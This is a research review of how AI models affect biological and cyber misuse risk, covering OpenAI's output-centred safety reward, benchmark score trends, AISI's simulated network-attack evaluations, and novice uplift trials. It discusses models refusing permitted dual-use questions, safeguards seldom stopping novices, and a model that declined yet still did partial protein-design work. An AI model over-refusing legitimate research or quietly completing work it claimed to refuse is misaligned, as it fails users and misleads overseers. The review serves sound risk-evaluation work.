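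A model that must either comply or refuse has no good way to handle virology questions. If it refuses them all, it fails many students and researchers to stop very few attackers. If it answers in full, an attacker gets the same answer as everyone else. Training it to guess the user's intent helps only when the wording reveals it. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI asked the company's o3 model for the same technical information about fireworks in two ways. It answered one request in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

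Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025, is to judge the answer instead of the person asking. The model learns to choose between answering fully, giving general information without operational detail, and declining with an explanation and safer suggestions. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

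r = h × s.

As an illustration, a detailed answer that would enable serious harm might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a useful overview might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Under this reward, a model does better by saying something safe and useful than by refusing outright. The reward also gives the model guidance on what a good response to a harmful request looks like, which Bai and colleagues had found missing in 2022.

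OpenAI changed its written rules at the same time. Its graders used to check whether a user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing. They now check whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, which is close to checking whether it would lower the misuse threshold.

Yuan and colleagues compared the methods on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, the researchers also trained two models that differed only in training method. The model trained with the new method was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on malicious ones overall, though slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illegal acts. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, rated 90% of that model's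 answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse.

On 620 biology requests, the matched models were equally safe, but the new method's answers were more helpful. GPT-5 and o3 differed more. Among the answers that broke the rules, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. An average compliance rate would understate this improvement because it doesn't measure how serious the failures are.

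These results measure the answers, but not what a person could do with them. The method assumes that the danger lies mostly in operational detail. That is probably right for someone who already knows the field, but a beginner may gain a lot from an overview that explains which terms to look up and which problems to expect. Most of the novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported little trouble getting answers.

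Under a rule about answers alone, a model also can't give a vaccine researcher details that it withholds from an attacker. To treat them differently, a developer has to know something about the user. Anthropic has begun to separate users by offering the same model in two forms. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 differs from Fable 5.2 only in its more permissive safeguards, mainly for biology and computer security.

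## How large are the jumps in dangerous skills from one release to the next?

Researchers give successive models the same test, with no human user, to track how good each model's help is when it complies. The difference between two models' scores roughly measures the jump between releases.

### Virology

Researchers at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and two universities built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure practical laboratory knowledge. It has 322 questions, often with images. According to TIME, a typical question describes a virus being grown, the cells and conditions used, and what went wrong, then asks for the most likely cause. The designers wanted to test knowledge that experienced colleagues pass on to each other and that a web search would not turn up. They chose methods with both beneficial and harmful uses and left out overtly hazardous material.

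Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. The score is low partly because each question has 4 to 10 statements and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones. If a question has six statements and someone judges each correctly with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right is q⁶. A score of 22.1% then corresponds to being right about 78% of the statements.

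The table combines scores from TIME and SecureBio with those collected on TakeOverBench's web page *Biological weapons development*. The last column is only illustrative because it relies on the same six-statement assumption.

| Model | Date | VCT score | Source | Statements right, if six per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 26.9% | TIME | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 33.6% | TIME | 83% |
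| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | TakeOverBench | 84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31% | TakeOverBench | 82% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | TIME | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | TakeOverBench | 88% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* | 90% |

The top score doubled in two years. It rose 17 points in the ten months to April 2025, but only 10 in the next fourteen months. A single release has added anything from a couple of points to nearly nine. Newer models don't always score higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two figures come from different sources and the set-ups may have differed.

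In May 2026, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gave higher scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models, without naming them. This seems inconsistent with SecureBio's own results. In April, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5's score of 52.0% was the highest of any leading model it had tested. GPT-5.6 Sol, which set a new record in June, scored about 54% without Codex, OpenAI's agent software. The higher range may come from a subset of the questions or from different software around the model. SecureBio's figures are probably the better guide to progress, because SecureBio tests the models listed on its public dashboard in identical configurations.

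The RAND Corporation's report covers more models but is less current. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, had 11 models answer biology questions and write protocols for common laboratory techniques, then graded the answers automatically. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did best, but their developers had already replaced both by the time the report came out in June 2025. The more lasting result is that scores rose with general reasoning ability, which suggests that a developer can unintentionally make a model better at dangerous biology just by improving its reasoning. The evidence that the automatic grader matches human experts is still preliminary.

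Scores on other biology tests rose faster, leaving little room for further gains. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) plots model scores on the main public tests. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts. By June 2025, they scored clearly above the experts and close to full marks on most tests, with VCT the main exception.

### Computer attacks

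Progress on computer attacks has been faster and seems to have sped up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested these skills since 2023, partly with exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

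AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks models can do. Its staff estimate how long each task would take a human expert, using timed attempts for over a third of the tasks and expert judgement for the rest. They then use a model's results to work out its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate was shortened in February 2026 to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, the time horizon would grow almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. The newer estimate rests on few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated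 a doubling time of 4.2 months from software engineering tests by METR, a research non-profit.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, it would take about 23 months to get from 16-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview just over six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5, and it completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks is a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time at such tasks. AISI thinks it is too early to say whether the two models are an exception or the start of a faster trend.

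The individual exercises test isolated skills, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours.

| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | none |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
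| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | not compared here | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | not compared here | 3 of 10 |

(A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point in its training. AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 is one higher than the one Anterola and colleagues gave.)

The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview looks larger when measured by completed attacks than by steps. Mythos Preview got six steps further, which is a moderate improvement, but completions rose from none to three, so a model could carry out the whole attack alone for the first time. Small gains in reliability matter a lot over 32 steps. If every step were equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each one to finish 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance to finish 60% of the time.

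Ten attempts per model is also a small sample, so two equally good checkpoints would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The later Mythos checkpoint is probably better, though, because in 3 of 10 attempts it also finished a second simulated attack that no model had finished before.

### Is it size or post-training?

Developers rarely publish enough detail to show how much of a jump comes from pre-training and how much from post-training. The best attempt to separate the two comes from research on political persuasion, a skill that matters for misuse because a propagandist could use a chatbot to argue with thousands of people.

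*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. AISI says the study later appeared in *Science*. Each person talked to one of 19 models, which the researchers had told to argue for a position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a percentage scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

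Across all the models, a tenfold increase in pre-training compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points in persuasion, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.19. An update to GPT-4o added more than that. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be the same size.

The margin over the hundredfold figure is small. The two versions' average effects were 8.62 and 11.76 points, and the difference of 3.14 is just below the predicted 3.19. The advantage over a tenfold increase is much clearer. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training, but they had to rely on outside estimates of GPT-4o's size and could not see what OpenAI had changed.

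When the researchers gave open-weight models of different sizes the same post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive, by 1.83 points per tenfold increase in computing. They found no reliable effect of size among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways (the estimate was 0.32 points, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85), apparently because the differences in post-training were large enough to obscure any effect of size.

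Someone without a developer's resources could produce a jump in a model's persuasiveness after its release. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of a small open-weight Llama model. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

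The share of claims that fact-checking rated as accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer, more persuasive version of GPT-4o than for the older one. That loss of accuracy may not matter to a propagandist, but it would be a serious handicap in a laboratory, so a jump in persuasion is little evidence that a model is more useful for other kinds of misuse.

For virology, the evidence is looser but suggests that both pre-training compute and reasoning training matter. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about 5.5 times as much compute to pre-train GPT-4.5 as GPT-4o, and TIME reports that a preview of GPT-4.5 scored almost 10 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on the Virology Capabilities Test. The preview scored 28%, according to TakeOverBench, while o1, an earlier OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, scored 35%. Reasoning training seems likely to explain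 o1's lead, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed how large o1 is.

The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview are the closest thing to a same-model comparison for computer attacks. AISI concludes from them that a notable jump in capability can happen without a new release, though it does not say what Anthropic changed between the checkpoints. If the skill needed for misuse can change between two versions of one model, a test of the earlier version may already be out of date when the public gets the later one.

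### Why scores are hard to compare

Scores from different releases can be hard to compare because the test sets change. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) refers to a second version of VCT, dated July 2026, with 279 questions instead of 322. OpenAI has used a separate set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, on which the average human score is 40%, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A score of 45% is double the experts' average on the original VCT but only slightly above the human average on OpenAI's set. Both are virology troubleshooting tests from SecureBio, so a reader could easily mistake their results for a single series.

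Even on a fixed test, the size of the measured jump depends on which version of a model the testers had. In April 2026, a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on SecureBio's World-Class Bio, a test of very rare biological knowledge. SecureBio later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for the older model. The jump between the two generations is therefore about 9 or 15 points, depending on which GPT-5.5 score is used.

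Tools, prompts and computing budgets have similar effects. In the persuasion experiments, telling models to rely on facts and evidence raised their average effect from 8.34 points to 10.60, more than the predicted gain from ten times the pre-training. For its time horizons, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per task. This keeps the comparison fair in one sense, but recent models benefit more from a larger budget, so a low limit probably makes the jump between generations look smaller than it is. In the simulated network attack, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

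Refusals can change which model appears more capable. GPT-5.2 declined about 16% of World-Class Bio and scored 56.2% on the questions it answered, higher than the April checkpoint of GPT-5.5. If each refusal counts as a wrong answer, GPT-5.2's score falls to about 47% and GPT-5.5 comes out ahead. Scores that count refusals as wrong answers reflect willingness to answer as well as ability. Excluding refusals can also distort the comparison, because the questions a model agrees to answer may be easier or harder than the others. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of a SecureBio test on dangerous human pathogens, so its high score on the remainder is weak evidence of how it would do on the full test.

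It isn't always clear what counts as a refusal. In one protein-design task, SecureBio found that the GPT-5.5 checkpoint declined in every run but often still did enough of the work to earn points. Testing helpful-only models avoids much of this problem. On a task about screening DNA orders, the version of GPT-5.6 Sol meant for release refused outright, while the helpful-only version set a new record. A series based only on the public versions would have shown no ability on this task.

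Tests also stop measuring improvement once models get nearly everything right, so a flat line may look like a pause in progress. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model it tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, and that some scored perfectly on every run of a task. AISI has the same problem with its tests of computer attacks. When AISI removes its token limit, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon, and its longest task would take an expert only 12 hours. The recent estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 therefore have very uncertain upper bounds.

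### From a model's score to a person's chances

A high score on VCT means a model can often find the fault when an expert has written the question and included the relevant observations. A beginner would have to notice and describe those observations first. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so a person with access to a model evidently can't count on matching its score. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biology filters switched off, so ordinary users may get less help than those scores imply.

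Ho and Berg argue that low scores are more informative than high ones, because a model that fails these tests probably adds little risk, while one that passes might or might not help an amateur. Written questions don't test hands-on skills or access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of hands-on skills, and they regard VCT as substantially better evidence than the other common biology tests because it focuses on practical knowledge. Even so, nobody can convert a rise from 44% to 54% into a change in the misuse threshold, because the score doesn't measure what people of different skill levels would do with the answers.

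For computer attacks, a model's score is closer to what a user could achieve, because the model carries out the attack instead of advising on it. In AISI's simulation, staff only had to direct the model and give it a budget and access to the network. The model started inside a small, vulnerable network with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real attacker would have to find a way in and avoid detection, and AISI did not test how much skill that takes with a given model.

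## Do beginners with a model do better than beginners without one?

The most direct way to find out is a randomized controlled trial. Researchers recruit people who can't yet do a task, randomly choose which of them get a model, have everyone attempt the task and compare the results. People who choose to use a model may be more motivated or more able than people who don't. Random assignment should roughly even out such differences, so a gap too large to be luck is probably due to the model.

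By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether it could help a novice do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. That question prompted a trial comparing novices with and without models, as one of the people who ran it explains in a post for METR (2026). Two trials published in February 2026 seem to give opposite answers. In the laboratory trial, novices with models finished the main task no more often than those without, but in the on-screen trial they got more than three times as many answers right.

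### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants were novices, defined as people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100, so the participants were not a cross-section of the public.

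Seventy-seven people were randomly assigned to a group with language models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Firewalls blocked the second group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. The first group could use any of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. Before they were assigned to groups, all participants had four hours of training in how to use language models.

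Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring genetic material in a sample. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus were the core tasks because together they stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The laboratory had everything participants needed, but nobody told them how to use it or which materials to ask for. They could try each task as often as they liked.

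The participants knew whether they had a model, but the scientists who scored their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together. Hong and colleagues also registered their main measure in advance, so they could not pick a more striking one afterwards. They did lower the pass mark for virus production after the trial, because they had supplied too little of one ingredient for the original mark to be realistic. They made this change before learning who was in which group.

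These precautions matter because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, paid for part of the trial, and developers would presumably welcome a finding of little uplift. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 |
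| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 |
| Producing virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% | 1.58 |

None of these differences is statistically significant by the usual standard. The difference in growing cells comes closest, as a gap that large in favour of models would turn up about 6% of the time if they made no difference. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. Model users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

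Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group reached the step. (Active Site gives the count as 16 of 17 in its summary.) The steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, and the same people attempted all the tasks. An analysis of each person's furthest step is more informative. It estimates an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

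### What nine completions can rule out

Four people with models and five without finished all three core tasks. So few finished that luck could reverse the result. Two more finishers in the model group would have put it ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%.

The 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the observed result. Given the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, models could lower completion to 1.6% or raise it to 17%. On this measure, the trial can't show whether models hinder beginners or help them considerably.

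The trial rules out a large gain in percentage points. When they planned it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, a difference of almost 22 points. The interval for the actual difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, far below what they expected. But the interval for the ratio still includes the expected value of about 2.1. Mid-2025 models clearly did not enable large numbers of novices to finish this work in eight weeks, but they could have doubled a small chance of finishing. Doubling a small chance matters when the group of potential attackers is large, as in Righetti's estimates.

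If models really had raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. The planners had misjudged how hard the tasks were, especially assembling DNA, where they expected 58.5% of the internet group to succeed but only 18% did.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis that allows for differences in ability between participants. It estimates that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true figure is above 1. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79, because the analysis also uses results from the separate tasks. Combining results this way is more sensible if language models help with all the tasks to a similar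 degree. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is best read as a reasonable guess about the size of the effect.

The participants who finished the core sequence seem to have been much better at this work than the rest. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce virus, so anyone who succeeded at both DNA assembly and virus production had finished the sequence. If success at those two tasks were unrelated, about 2.2% of the internet group and 2.8% of the model group would have managed both. The actual figures were two to three times higher.

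The cell-growing results were similar. A reasoning score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), and access to models was associated with about 1.8 times the odds. Prior biology experience made no clear difference within the narrow range the trial allowed.

The effect on the misuse threshold depends on the task and the stated chance of success. If the stated chance for growing cells is 60%, the average participant reaches it with a model but not without one. For the core sequence, the average participant falls short of any stated chance above 7%, with or without a model. A real attacker would also need a laboratory and materials, which the trial supplied, but might have more than the trial's eight weeks.

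### The same question on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes a trial in which researchers at Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio had 57 novices answer biology questions or write code. The novices had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and they did no lab work in the trial. They had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

Ten of the 57 participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. Over two months, they answered written questions from six tests, alternating between using models and working without them, so each served as their own comparison. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single computing task, with or without models.

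Overall, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval belongs to an odds ratio. For an accuracy of p,

odds = p ÷ (1 − p).

The uplift is large, but "4.16 times more accurate" overstates it because 4.16 is a ratio of odds. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%, or 3.6 times the starting figure. The rounded accuracies of 17% and 5% give a ratio of 3.4. Converting the ends of the interval in the same way gives ratios of about 2.4 and 5.3.

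The two ratios differ more when success is common. On one coding task, people averaged 16.7% without models and 77.8% with them, so the score was 4.7 times as high and the odds were 17.5 times as high. About 15 people did each coding task. If this one was graded pass or fail, the scores would fit one success among six people without models and seven among nine with them.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models. Virologists scored 22.2%, but the comparison favors the novices, who had up to an hour and a half per question while the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes. Both groups of novices had the same time limit, so extra time can't explain the gap between them.

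The fivefold gain on this test also reflects a much smaller gain in accuracy on individual statements. If each question has six statements, as assumed earlier, the novices went from judging about 61% of statements correctly, not much better than guessing, to about 81%.

Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, by almost 24 points on one test.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
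|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

On the first two tests, novices would have done much better by copying the best model's answers. But they had several models to choose from, and about half expressed uncertainty when the models disagreed. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices did better than they would have by copying the best model, so the person sometimes adds something.

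Models gave no uplift on one long virology design task, where participants scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for the task, and they suspect this left little for a model to add. If so, much of the models' help on other tasks may have come from finding the right source. This result comes from only one task, done by about 15 people, and part of the instructions was missing by mistake.

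The researchers report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, the figure that attracted most attention. A language model labelled participants' written comments to produce it, so anyone who never mentioned safeguards counts towards the 89.6%. "Reported little difficulty" would wrongly suggest that the figure came from a survey question.

The labels look noisy, too. The same process found mentions of a model refusing in comments from 22% of the internet-only participants, who had no model. The published percentages also fit a total of 77, but only 57 people took part, so some were probably counted more than once. It is fair to conclude that safeguards seldom stopped these novices from working on dual-use test questions, but not that they would respond the same way to someone openly planning an attack.

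### Smaller studies, and almost nothing on hacking

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot with ten of its staff, none of whom had worked in a wet laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a three-day exercise in which participants had to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five people had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

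If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time. The second attempt adds little evidence. One more person succeeded in each group, which should bring the totals to four and two, but the paper reports four and three. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to hide any benefit of having a model to ask.

The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. An earlier version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio repeatedly gave participants instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. o1 didn't have this problem, but participants complained that reading its long, detailed answers slowed the work down.

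The researchers concluded that future trials should use tasks that hardly anyone can finish without AI, so that any uplift is easy to detect. But if hardly anyone can finish with AI either, the trial has very few successes to compare, as Hong and colleagues found in theirs. Scoring intermediate steps, which both teams recommend, is probably better.

AISI has reported stronger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they had a model as when they had only the internet, and the institute tested the plans in a real laboratory. AISI's internal studies also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Both results suggest that models lower the skill needed, but neither shows how much is still needed. A fivefold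 rise could be from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, and the success of some novices with a model doesn't show how many would have failed without one.

For computer attacks, there seems to be no published controlled trial that compares novices with and without a model. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) comes closest. It is a case study of one student in hacking competitions, where contestants search for hidden text much as models do in AISI's exercises. The student, who co-wrote the paper, had never entered such a competition, but she was studying computer science and had about six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems.

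She used an open-source agent that runs standard security tools to attempt five challenges from the previous year's Austrian national competition. For comparison, the study surveyed 29 people who had tried the same challenges. The study found that the agent helped her get started by giving her an overview of each problem and a structure for tackling it. She tried many strategies and spent little time on each.

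Schachner and Wachter rightly decline to run a statistical test on one person. More than half of the 29 people in the comparison group said they used AI to automate parts of their work, so the group isn't a baseline without AI, and they reported their solution times from memory. The study makes it plausible that an agent can help a technically trained beginner get started on hacking exercises, but it can't show how much of her progress came from the agent or how someone without her background would have done.

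This gap is awkward because models' scores on the tests described earlier rose fastest in computer attacks. An agent can do much of the work of such an attack itself, so a trial would need to measure how much the user still contributes. The third group that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, in which the model works alone, would be especially useful in such a trial.

### Why the screen and the laboratory disagree

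Part of the disagreement comes from how the results are expressed. The headline figure of 1.42 for the laboratory is a ratio of success rates, while the 4.16 for the screen is a ratio of odds. As a ratio of success rates, the screen result is about 3.5. The intervals for the two success-rate ratios, 0.74 to 2.62 for the laboratory and roughly 2.4 to 5.3 for the screen, overlap slightly.

Ratios also have less room to grow when the baseline is high. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so even a perfect model could have raised that success rate at most 1.8-fold. On screen, the novices without models started at 5%, which left much more room. In percentage points, the gains were about the same, at 13.6 for growing cells and 12 or 13 overall on screen.

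A real difference probably remains, and the obvious explanation is manual skill. *From Protocol to Pipette (2026)*, a commentary on the two trials, argues that AI is removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. Some of the laboratory evidence supports this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because someone learning to handle living cells would rather watch a person do it. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less confident that the models were helping, while those without them became more confident that models would have helped.

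But the novices' lack of manual skill doesn't explain the results for individual tasks very well. Models helped most clearly with growing cells, which depends heavily on technique and a trained eye. The model group did worse only at assembling DNA, which involves far more planning at a computer. The models often got that planning wrong, suggesting incorrect sequences and materials. So the models of mid-2025 were also unreliable at some of the intellectual work, at least when novices were asking the questions.

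The novices with models got answers faster but could not tell whether the answers were right. They sent in their first request for DNA-assembly materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. The same weakness appeared in the on-screen trial, where novices with models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. Mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a written test, where each one affects a single question, because a laboratory mistake can spoil several days' work and every later step depends on getting the earlier ones right. Novices are also likely to describe a problem less well than the experts who write benchmark questions.

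Poor use of the models may also account for some of the gap. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph would often have been the easiest way to ask about something they could see but not name. However, Hong and colleagues found that people who used models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is fairly weak evidence that better use wouldn't help, because people may have turned to the models most when they were already in trouble, and the amount of text someone exchanges with a model is a poor measure of how good their questions are.

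It is hard to tell how much each of these explanations contributes because the two trials had different participants, tasks, time limits and scoring. A trial could separate the explanations by having novices plan an experiment with a model, then carry out half of the plans themselves while trained technicians carry out the rest. If the technicians succeeded where the novices failed, the obstacle would be the novices' lack of practical skill, whereas if both groups failed, it would be the plans.

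That experiment would also cover a route to misuse that neither trial tested. *From Protocol to Pipette* points out that a novice could use a model to design an experiment and send the design to a "cloud laboratory", a company whose staff or robots carry out work for remote customers. The novice would then avoid most of the physical difficulty, although the company could notice what it was making.

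## Do people gain more from each new model than from the last?

The laboratory trial recorded participants' questions to the models, the models' answers, and the participants' work at the bench. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used these records with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND to see how many people failed because of a bad plan rather than poor technique. They found that the models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. A novice should therefore gain more from a 2026 model, but nobody seems to have repeated the trial with newer models.

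### How many novices had a workable plan

The reanalysis examined the DNA-assembly task closely. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 and pick a suitable method for joining them. A person can make both choices entirely at a computer, so Rodriguez and colleagues expected a model with enough context to get them right. The choices were also fairly easy to check in the participants' notebooks.

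Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the model group as asking for the right materials, but many of them had asked for several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 of the 56 made the correct DNA, the original count suggested that most had failed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted, using the pieces and method in each person's last attempt.

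| Model group (77 people) | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a method that would work | not counted | 29 |
| Made the correct DNA | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with the right choices | 21% | 41% |

Of the 60 people who asked for materials, 31 ended up with a plan that could not have worked, however good their technique. This fits the account of Joe Torres, who helped run the trial and told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

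If all 60 had made the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. If a third of those had then finished all three core tasks, as four of the original 12 did, about 11% of the group would have finished instead of 5%. This estimate is generous, because the people who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues also treat 41% as an upper limit, since the others might have failed in the lab anyway.

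The recount weakens the argument that the trial measured a manual-skill barrier that no chatbot could lower. But it covers only the model group, so it doesn't show that the models did more damage than a search engine would have.

### Why better advice may not mean better results

A chart in the reanalysis shows the accuracy of models' advice rising from mid-2025 to 2026. In its summary illustration, the older model recommends the wrong pieces and the wrong method, and the newer one gets both right. The mid-2025 models were also much less reliable when the question was badly written. This difference in reliability may matter as much as the gain in accuracy, because novices often write bad questions.

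But no novice has tried to follow the newer advice in a laboratory. A better first answer would also change what the person asked next, so old transcripts can't show how a whole conversation with a newer model would have gone. Of the 29 people who had a workable plan, 17 still failed.

The 2026 models also remain poor at planning an entire experiment. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of designing and planning DNA-cloning experiments, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol. Many of the failures were near misses, with errors that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely catch, and few came from a lack of basic knowledge.

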